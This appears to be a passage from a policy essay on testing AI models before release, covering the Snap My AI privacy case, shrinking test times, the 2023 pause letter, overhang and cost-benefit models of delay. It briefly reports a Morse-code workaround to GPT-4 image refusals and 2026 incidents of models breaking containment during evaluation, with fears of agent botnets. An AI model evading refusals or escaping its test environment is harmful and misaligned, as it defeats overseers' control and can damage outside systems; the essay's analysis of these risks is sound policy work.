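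The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, describes Snap's risk assessments of My AI in *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024). Snap dated the first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch, and the second 13 April, six days before it gave My AI to every Snapchat user in the country. When the ICO informally asked to see the assessment in May, Snap declined, calling it a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO then formally demanded it, and Snap produced a third and a fourth version that month.

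In October the regulator provisionally found that Snap's risk assessment before launch had been inadequate. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from British users until it had assessed the risks properly, according to ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In November Snap submitted a fifth version of the assessment, with a much more detailed analysis of the risks to teenagers. The commissioner found that this version complied with the law, and closed the case in May 2024 without an enforcement notice.

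Snap did not have a compliant assessment until almost nine months after it launched the product, and the ICO never ordered it to take the product down. The first four versions of the assessment had recorded a high remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17, which would have obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launching. Snap said in a signed witness statement that it had recorded this by mistake in all four versions, and the commissioner accepted the explanation.

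Snap had released My AI in stages, which is normally a precaution, but the first users were much younger than the group Snap was testing it for. During the first stage, about 35% of the chatbot's daily users in Britain were aged 13 to 17, compared with about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users there in 2024.

The inquiry covered privacy, not whether the model could do anything dangerous, but it shows that a company building on someone else's model has its own risks to assess. Snap could not learn from OpenAI's tests of its models what would happen when Snap passed teenagers' messages and rough locations to OpenAI, or picked out keywords from the messages for advertising. In *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the rest of the industry to look at such risks before bringing products to market.

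### Did companies spend less time on testing after GPT-4?

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that the company had squeezed the final safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Post's account and the OECD's account of several months of outside testing can both be true, though they seem to conflict. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes outside testers starting with early versions during development, whereas the Post was writing about the last tests before launch. Months of work on early versions are valuable for finding problems to fix, but less useful for deciding whether the finished model is safe, because the model has changed by then.

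The GPT-4o system card is dated 8 August, 87 days after the model's launch. OpenAI had said in May that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed reports on a model's capabilities before deployment, a statement that two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, cited in a letter to Altman. The group may well have reviewed such reports for GPT-4o, but the public could not read the full account until August. OpenAI (2025) dated the GPT-4.5 system card 27 February 2025, the day of that model's release, and reported no significant increase in safety risk over existing models.

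In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. That same month METR said on the record that its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 model took a relatively short time and used only simple supporting software.

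Other models came out before their safety documents or without them. Google offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a short model card some weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

| Product | Time or delay | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About seven months from the end of training to release, including six months of safety work | OpenAI |
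| Bing preview (February 2023) | An early GPT-4 in public use for about five weeks before its official release | Microsoft, reported by Fortune |
| My AI (February 2023) | First risk assessment three days before launch, compliant one almost nine months after | ICO |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | One week for the final safety tests | Washington Post (**unnamed sources**) |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | System card 87 days after launch | Date on the card from OpenAI |
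| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | System card on the day of release | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's newest models in April 2025 | Days for some testers | Financial Times (**unnamed sources**) |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend. Testing times at OpenAI probably fell after GPT-4, since the company in effect explained why in its reply to the Financial Times. It is harder to say whether the tests got worse. OpenAI was still inventing many of its methods in 2022, and a test that took weeks to design may take an afternoon to repeat. But automated tests check for dangers that somebody has already thought of. People need time to find others, and the GPT-4 tester's remark about two months suggests that a week is not enough.

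Faster development could further shorten the time for testing. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026, it had to warn investors about risks to its business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that one risk is that new models may arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard if AI begins to build its own successors.

### What a test at release misses

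Even a long and careful assessment would miss some harms, because they depend on what happens to the model afterwards. For example, developers add tools to it. During the tests of GPT-4, one expert connected it to a search engine for scientific papers, a database of molecules and a chemical catalogue. GPT-4 used these tools to find substitutes for a leukaemia drug, and anyone could in principle order the substitutes. This example was harmless, but OpenAI noted that the same method might find alternatives to dangerous compounds. Without the tools, GPT-4 would have looked less capable. Outside companies were about to connect it to thousands of tools that OpenAI had never seen, so no test in March 2023 could have covered them all.

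A later version of the system card gives another example. Users could sometimes get GPT-4 to make pictures with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, by writing requests in Morse code that it refused in English. Shane Jones, a software engineer at another company, made the problem public. OpenAI could not have tested the two models together before GPT-4's launch, because DALL-E 3 came out months later. But it could have caught the problem by assessing GPT-4 again when it connected the two.

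People also behave differently as they get used to a model. OpenAI pointed out that false answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more truthful, because users who have found it reliable on subjects they know stop checking it on others. A few weeks of testing by experts who are looking for errors will not reproduce this loss of caution. It also will not show what happens when many organizations rely on the same model. If several banks used GPT-4 to assess risks to the economy, for example, they might all make the same mistake at once, even if each bank's own tests found no problem.

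GPT-4's testers examined only what the model could do. Their work on weapons was not meant to estimate how likely someone was to use the model to build one. A developer has to combine the model's capabilities with the likelihood of misuse to know the risk, and evidence about who misuses a model comes mostly after release.

Tests before release are still useful. They led to the safeguards that reduced GPT-4's forbidden answers, and an assessor who finds a severe danger at that stage can still prevent it. But they work best as the first of several assessments, with new ones when the developer adds tools, changes the model or learns something from its users. Staged release is one way to arrange this. During Bing's preview, early users discovered the trouble with long conversations before most people had access.

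### When models caused harm before release

All of these assessments were supposed to happen before a model could reach outside systems, but in 2026 models did so while developers were still testing or training them, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face and the September training run that gained internet access. Senator Chris Van Hollen wrote on 12 September that OpenAI had reported "multiple instances" of models breaking containment during evaluation and causing security incidents. He wanted GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, withdrawn from public use if the company could not guarantee its safety (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)).

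Neither a withdrawal nor a strict release gate would have prevented these accidents, because the models were still being tested. In some ways testing is the riskiest stage, because testers give dangerous tasks to a version of the model that rarely refuses them. If the barrier between the test and the internet fails, a capable model may continue its task in the real world. ARC deliberately put GPT-4 in touch with a TaskRabbit worker, and the model was too weak for this to matter much. By 2026, testers could no longer rely on outside contact being deliberate or on models being too weak to do much harm, so the test environment needed its own safety assessment.

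The incidents moved the debate towards what companies do with models internally. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, a question that applies even to models without customers. Anthropic's proposals also changed during the year. In June it called for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving the government power to block or deter the deployment of models that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. It also called for developers to secure their whole development environment, though mainly against thieves and spies.

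In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalled that Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments for models that companies sell. He now proposed that the assessments also cover training and internal use, and that government agencies or licensed third parties carry out the compulsory tests (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the assessments would take place before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model. Anthropic had already begun to assess its own training and internal use.

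A company learns a lot about a model by using it, so if nobody may use a new model until an assessor has approved it, the assessor has to do without that evidence. A sensible rule would probably apply staged release to the company's own staff, letting a few employees use the model under close monitoring and with few permissions, then widening access as the results came in.

It's also hard for outsiders to judge a company's internal assessment. Millions of users can find problems that the developer of a public model missed, as happened with Bing, but a model used only inside a company doesn't get that scrutiny. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and some had started work at Anthropic by November. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the idea but wrote that companies were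 not giving the evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubted that anyone could set requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game. He pointed out that the large developers already tested their models and brought in outsiders, but faced no consequences if the tests went badly.

A government tester could impose consequences if it had the powers and the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an American framework that would require CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI keeping up with every new model. The institute suggested that, with only about five frontier developers to cover,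 a government-run assessment might be faster than building a new industry of private assessors. Assessing models used inside companies would add to the work, because a company may train and use several versions for each one it sells.

It is also less clear when to test a model for internal use than for release. Everyone involved in a release knows that the tests must come before the release date, but internal use tends to begin with a few researchers and spread, with no obvious point at which to stop and check. Amodei proposed a law that would create one by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, much longer than Anthropic's own wait of 14 days.

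## Should AI development or release wait for risk assessment?

In 2023, thousands of people asked for a longer wait than 60 to 90 days. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, and its letter is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4.

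### The 2023 pause letter

The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. If the developers could not arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols would have to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers would set up new regulators, track large pools of computing power and make companies liable for harm.

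The pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute applied to training, not release. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that products already on the market could stay and that most AI research could continue. The pause would not have required anyone to withdraw Bing's chatbot or My AI, or to assess them again.

It was also unclear which models the pause would cover. The institute suggested judging how powerful a model was by the total computing power used to train it. But OpenAI had kept the details of GPT-4's training secret, so a rival could only have guessed what the limit was.

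More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Marcus signed, as did Bengio and Russell, who had advised the institute's staff on the text. By 5 May there were 27,565 signatures. A few early signatures were false, because the letter leaked before the institute was ready to check names.

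The people who could have ordered a pause did not sign. Communications of the ACM noted that Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai were not among the signatories. Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Pichai would not commit to a pause when asked about one. Even Pierre Baldi, a computer scientist who signed on the first day, told Murray, a writer at his university, that he doubted a real worldwide pause was possible.

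The Future of Life Institute's open letter did not bring about a pause. In September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (Gizmodo, *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI*, 2023). Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop. He blamed a "race to the bottom", in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might.

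OpenAI's own behaviour is harder to classify. Altman told the Senate that the company was not yet training GPT-5, so it may have gone without training a successor for much of the period anyway. In that case, a binding pause would have disrupted OpenAI's work little. It would also have achieved little there unless the company had used the time to agree on safety protocols with its rivals.

The letter had more effect on politics. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and reported that voters had begun to raise such fears with pollsters. The European Union strengthened its draft AI law, Congress held hearings, and Britain prepared a summit on AI safety. But Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organizers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers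 they needed to persuade. In a comment for the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Marcus pointed out that no new laws had passed.

### Arguments for waiting

A company that delays a safe model loses some months of sales, but a company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot get them back. This difference is a reason to wait when nobody knows whether a model is safe. The institute pointed out that societies had already held back other technologies that might have catastrophic effects, such as human cloning and changes to inherited human genes. Its preferred precedent was the work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, when scientists stopped some experiments because of possible hazards, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules, and then resumed.

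But waiting helps only if someone uses the time to learn about the risks, for instance by testing a model during a six-month delay in its release. The comparison with Asilomar is also weaker than it looks. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* points out that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do.

The argument for waiting is strongest for models that could cause severe and lasting harm, and weak for a chatbot whose mistakes are minor, such as getting the year wrong. OpenAI reported that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to produce a weapon, so in March 2023 the argument mainly supported caution about its successors.

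**The burden of proof.** Marcus compared AI with medicines, and Amodei compared it with cars and aircraft. Makers of all these products have to show that they are safe before selling them. Six months after its letter, the Future of Life Institute proposed the same rule for AI, under which developers would have to prove their systems "safe, secure, and ethical" to get a licence. The rule makes sense because the maker knows the product best, profits from it and can pay for the tests. If regulators had to prove danger instead, developers could release systems with untested risks.

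A drug trial tests something narrow, such as whether a certain dose helps patients with a certain disease more than it harms them, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test. Nobody could have proved GPT-4 safe beyond a reasonable doubt with the tests of 2023, so requiring such proof would have amounted to a ban of unknown length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants much stricter control of AI than Amodei does, but he too thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature.

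A more workable rule would require developers to prove specific claims, such as that a model gives a novice no meaningful help with a pathogen, and to provide more evidence as the possible harm grows. The institute's letter includes the idea of scaling evidence to possible harm, alongside the stricter standard. Even under such a rule, a developer may hide what it knows. Homeland Security News Wire gives the example of Boeing, which concealed the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, even though aviation is one of the industries that AI regulators are supposed to imitate.

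**Time for safety research.** A pause could give researchers time to learn how to control the next model before anyone builds it. But Amodei (September 2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He thought studying them to learn about the risks of advanced AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that the models of 2026 were much better subjects, and that an extra year or two of research on them before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

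Amodei is probably right that safety researchers can do more with today's models. But he undervalues what people could have done with a pause in 2023. The institute also wanted to use it to set up auditing, regulators and ways to track computing power, none of which required a more capable model. Amodei told the Senate that summer that the science of testing AI was in its infancy. GPT-4 was already good enough for researchers to practise their tests on.

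If he is right that the best moment for research is when models are almost dangerous, companies have to recognize that moment and stop then, when they already have a nearly dangerous model. It is also unclear whether a year or two would be enough. Lifland doubts it and thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risk very small.

### Arguments against waiting

**Learning from real use.** OpenAI's iterative deployment relies on users to find faults that the developer missed, as Bing users did in long conversations. A company that doesn't release a model can't learn from users in this way. This is an argument against delaying release, but the 2023 letter called for a pause in training. During that pause, people could have kept using GPT-4, and OpenAI could have kept learning from them.

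The value of releasing a model to learn from its users depends on the kind of harm. Millions of users are very good at finding frequent, visible failures, which the developer can fix before they do much damage. But the first report of a rare catastrophe may come too late. Staged release keeps most of the benefit of learning from users, provided that somebody with the power to act reads their reports.

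**Delayed benefits.** Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to accept that, if Amodei is right, a six-month delay would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived.

A training pause would delay only the benefits that new models could add, since doctors and scientists could keep using existing ones. A serious accident might also set medicine back further than a pause would, by destroying public trust or causing governments to ban the technology. The delay would still do harm, which has to be weighed against the reduction in risk. Amodei, who feels that harm personally, now thinks some slowing is worth it.

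**Rivals and China.** If one company stops, its competitors can overtake it. A US law would solve this problem among American companies but would not bind Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute replied in 2023 that a six-month pause was too short for others to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control.

The first reply is about right for a pause of six months. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A six-month pause could use up that whole lead if the follower kept its pace, but a follower makes much of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has nothing new to learn from a leader that has stopped. For this reason, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause, a rival six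 months behind takes 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. The model's figures are assumptions, but the effect is plausible. The United States could probably stop for six months without losing its lead, though not for the many years that Lifland thinks necessary.

The second reply works only if the rival's government also fears the danger. If it thinks the danger is exaggerated, it will see the pause as an opportunity. Amodei's answer, as in 2023, is to protect the American lead by guarding chips and models. But chip controls may do little to stop Chinese researchers from finding better training methods, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025).

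Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told Axios in 2023 that China already required approval for products such as chatbots. He took this as proof that governments can slow releases if they choose to. The requirement is weaker evidence that they would slow training, which a government might encourage even while it restricts what the public may use.

A pause would need verification, because it protects nobody if some participants secretly continue. According to InfoCom, Anthropic warned in June 2026 that training runs are easier to hide than nuclear facilities and that the temptation to cheat would be strong. The usual proposal is to monitor chips, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that would combine technical limits on hardware, chip tracking and legal powers to enforce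 a stop. Gan summarizes a similar plan for the United States and China from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works. Both countries would declare their computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites.

None of this existed in March 2023, so the institute asked for a verifiable pause when no one could verify one. Monitoring chips would also miss some progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* found that limits on computing power might slow the discovery of better methods only if they were set at a tenth to a hundredth of what frontier training used in 2025. Researchers could therefore obey a ban on large training runs and still make AI more efficient.

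Even one company's pause is hard to check from outside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its next training run or will see the day it begins. The writer still believes Anthropic delayed something, because its share prospectus also discloses a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Amodei's embedded evaluators could confirm such a delay if companies gave them enough access.

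**Present harms.** Some critics of the letter also criticized the companies. On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. The Future of Life Institute had cited one of their papers in the letter's first footnote, but they thought it had drawn the wrong lesson from the paper. In their view, talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted people from harm that companies were already causing. They listed worker exploitation, data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce.

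The critics were right about the pause itself, since stopping work on GPT-4's successor does nothing for an artist whose pictures a company has already used, or for a worker traumatized by filtering a chatbot's output. The Future of Life Institute replied that concerns about present harms and future risks are not mutually exclusive, and its letter did mention propaganda, lost jobs and liability. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, took the same view when she shared a statement on AI harms that Gebru had also signed. She quoted a working group's opinion that both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention", according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

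The little evidence available suggests that the letter did not draw attention away from present harms. Axios wrote six months later that the debate had focused intensely on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI. Even if the complaint were right, it would be a reason to add rules for existing products, not to let a company train a more dangerous one.

### Does a pause make the next step more dangerous?

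Another objection to a pause, known as the overhang argument, is that it could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Chips keep improving and companies keep building data centres during a pause, so a developer may have far more computing power at the end than it had at the start.

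The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power of frontier training runs was growing by a factor of four to five each year, a figure that also appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). At fivefold annual growth, computing power increases by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five) in six months. A company that has just trained a model with 100 units of computing power would have 500 units for its next model in a year, or about 1,118 if it had to wait six months longer.

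| Length of the pause | Extra computing power if growth is fourfold a year | Extra computing power if growth is fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 year | 4 times | 5 times |
| 3 years | 64 times | 125 times |

A reader who commented on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also arrived at 64 times for a three-year pause, assuming a company spent the same amount of money. The reader called this more than the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. 64 times is six doublings, and 2.2 times is a little over one. So on this reader's scale, a six-month pause adds about a fifth of the difference between those two models, which is noticeable but not enormous.

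These figures probably overstate the effect of a long pause. Computing power for training grows partly because companies spend more on it each year, and they would have less reason to increase spending if they could not train larger models. But they would still want chips to serve customers, and could switch these to training after the pause.

Without the pause, the company in the example would have trained its 500-unit model after 12 months and could have trained a 1,118-unit model after 18. With the pause, it goes straight to 1,118 units after 18 months. Even with a complete catch-up, the most powerful model arrives no earlier than it would have without the pause. For six months, the world avoids the dangers of the 500-unit model but also loses the chance to learn from it.

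A larger step is therefore worse only if people would have learned more from the intermediate model than from extra time with the old one, which might sometimes be true. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did little economic damage, but they alarmed Amodei because a more capable group with the same faults could have done far more. If a pause had skipped that generation of models, the first such incident might have involved more capable agents.

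The size of the step matters less if abilities grow smoothly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that general capabilities tend not to make large, sudden jumps, although performance on particular tasks sometimes does. This is only partly reassuring, because a jump in one particular ability, such as helping with a pathogen, may be what matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) finds that an early pause can lower risk in its model even without any safety research, but this may not hold if danger rises more than proportionally with the speed of progress.

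There is little historical evidence for overhangs. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause followed by a rapid return to the earlier trend, and found no examples. The closest case was the land speed record. However, governments rarely ban a technology and then lift the ban completely, so there may have been few cases to find.

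According to AI Impacts, a pause can cause rapid progress later only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can catch up with where they would have been without it. A government could avoid a sudden end by letting companies resume in stages, first with the 500-unit model and then, after an assessment, with the larger one. The 2023 letter contained no plan for this. That mattered little for a six-month pause, but a pause of several years would need such a plan.

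The second condition depends on what the pause covers. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining, during which its other research continues, will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. He expects a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research to do more, delaying the full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company keeps up the waits throughout the period in which AI takes it over. These estimates come from the group's own model and are very uncertain. They suggest that companies can catch up quickly after a stop in training if their research continues, so a pause in training alone may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause.

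*Against argument from overhang risk* answers the objection more generally by arguing that a pause slows progress directly, while faster progress afterwards is a side effect. The side effect can be larger, but anyone who claims this should have to show it, and nobody has done so for a six-month pause at the growth rates of 2023.

### Who wants to slow down now?

In 2023 most of the prominent people asking for a pause worked outside the leading AI companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the American government to help create a way to slow down. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI officially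 endorsed the letter.

The employees wanted the government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case pacing became necessary. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter was easy for the companies to support because it did not require them to give anything up, but it also addressed the main practical weakness of the 2023 letter, which had called for a verifiable pause before the tools for one existed.

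In September, Amodei went further and wanted companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan began with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The agreement between companies needs government help because American antitrust law may forbid competitors from jointly holding back their products, as The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* notes.

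The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, supported him. Of the three, only Musk was among the best-known signatories in 2023.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In November he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi noticed that only the first reason depends on other countries, and asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, his objection is practical, and better verification could remove it. If he wouldn't, his case depends on his confidence that companies can make AI safe while they build it, and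 thezvi could find no explanation for that confidence in the essay.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland supports Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days but thinks it is too short. His group estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

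They disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. If it takes a year or two, the American lead over China may be nearly long enough, and a domestic slowdown could work. If it takes many years, no lead is long enough, and an international agreement becomes necessary. Neither has shown that his estimate is right. But Lifland's plan leaves more room for error, because countries can end a pause early if the research goes well, while a company that has built a dangerous model too soon has no similar remedy. His plan also gives up more of AI's benefits and carries a greater risk that China uses the time to catch up.

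Others oppose any slowdown. President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written at length about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it, Freedom Bunker reported. Rules that only rich companies could afford to follow would also let the largest developers shut out newcomers.

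Le Pogam's concern would be a reason to limit the regulator's powers and to exempt small developers, as Altman's threshold did in 2023. The opposition in Washington and Beijing is harder to overcome, because both Amodei's third step and Lifland's plan need the two governments to agree. They have made a small start with a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Each government can use it to warn the other about an accident, but not to check whether the other has stopped training.

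## When is a delay for testing worth its cost?

Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long a wait is worthwhile, and a simple calculation helps to show what such a disagreement is about. Waiting for a test pays when:

chance of a serious flaw × chance that testing finds it × loss prevented > benefit per month × months of delay

Suppose a developer has finished a model with a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would do $20 billion of damage. If the flaw exists, two months of testing would have a 70% chance of finding it, and the developer could then fix it. Each month of use is worth $100 million to society, including the developer's profit. Testing would prevent $280 million of damage on average and the delay would cost $200 million, so society would be better off if the developer waited.

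The calculation is different for the company. If it would bear a tenth of the damage and earns $30 million a month from the model, a two-month delay saves it $28 million but costs it $60 million, so it releases the model without waiting.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Average damage prevented | $280 million | $28 million |
| Cost of a two-month delay | $200 million | $60 million |
| Longest delay worth accepting for this test | 2.8 months | About 4 weeks |

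The company makes the wrong choice because it gets 30% of the benefit of an early release but bears only 10% of the damage. If it bore 30% of the damage, it would weigh $84 million in expected damage against $60 million in benefit and wait. A company that bore all of the damage but still got only 30% of the benefit would be too cautious. If the flaw would do only $10 billion of damage, for example, the expected damage would be $140 million. Society would be better off with an immediate release, because the total benefit is $200 million, but this company would wait because its share of that benefit is only $60 million.

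These figures are invented, and small changes in them can reverse the answer. If the chance of a flaw is below about 1.4%, releasing the model at once is better for society, but no developer can estimate that chance so precisely. The calculation is therefore more useful for clear cases than for close ones.

The value of a test also depends on what would happen without it. If users would report the flaw quickly and the developer could switch the model off after $1 billion of damage, the test would prevent only $14 million of damage on average, and two months would be far too long to wait. This calculation illustrates the argument for iterative deployment, which fails if the developer has published the weights and so can't switch the model off.

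A two-month delay may also be the wrong length even when it is better than none. Suppose the first month of testing finds the flaw 50% of the time and the second month raises this to 70%. Each month costs $100 million, but the first prevents $200 million of damage and the second only $80 million. Society should then wait one month. But if the dangerous capabilities are found only in the second month, as one GPT-4 tester said some were, stopping after the first would waste most of the delay.

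### What if a rival releases first?

Suppose there is an even chance that a rival releases an equally good model with the same flaw at the start of the two months. If it does, the damage happens and users get the benefit even if the company waits. On average, waiting therefore prevents $140 million of damage and costs society $100 million. The delay is still worthwhile, but society gains half as much from it.

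The company now has more reason to release, because some customers who leave for the rival won't come back. If losing them costs another $50 million on average, the delay costs $110 million in total, while its benefit is at most $28 million.

The damage prevented and the benefit lost can shrink by different amounts. If the rival's model is free of the flaw, users have a safe substitute, so society loses little from the delay, which still prevents the full $280 million of damage. If the rival's model has the flaw but many customers can't easily switch to it, those customers go without and the damage happens anyway. The company that waits could help by telling its rival what the tests found, since both could then fix the flaw.

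### Waiting when nobody can switch back

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) generalizes this calculation to an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely. In the model, a sector should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster.

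In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and a disaster takes an average of 20 years to appear. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new one fully. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, it should take almost 60 years.

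A better technology should spread more slowly, though this seems odd, because its damage grows with its capabilities, while fast growth makes a short delay matter less to the total value of future output. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and sectors should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner, though still gradually.

The 40 and 60 years are not a forecast for AI. In the example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting sacrifices no output at first. If the new technology were 50% more productive from the start, about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula with the slower growth rate. The model also describes how a technology spreads through an economy over decades, so it is of little use for deciding whether one developer should test for another month.

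The model does support the idea that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors could correct the order, while a tax at the same rate for every sector would only slow adoption.

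### Learning by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger over time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only through use. In his model, the more people use AI in the first period, the more likely a regulator is to discover any harm before the second period.

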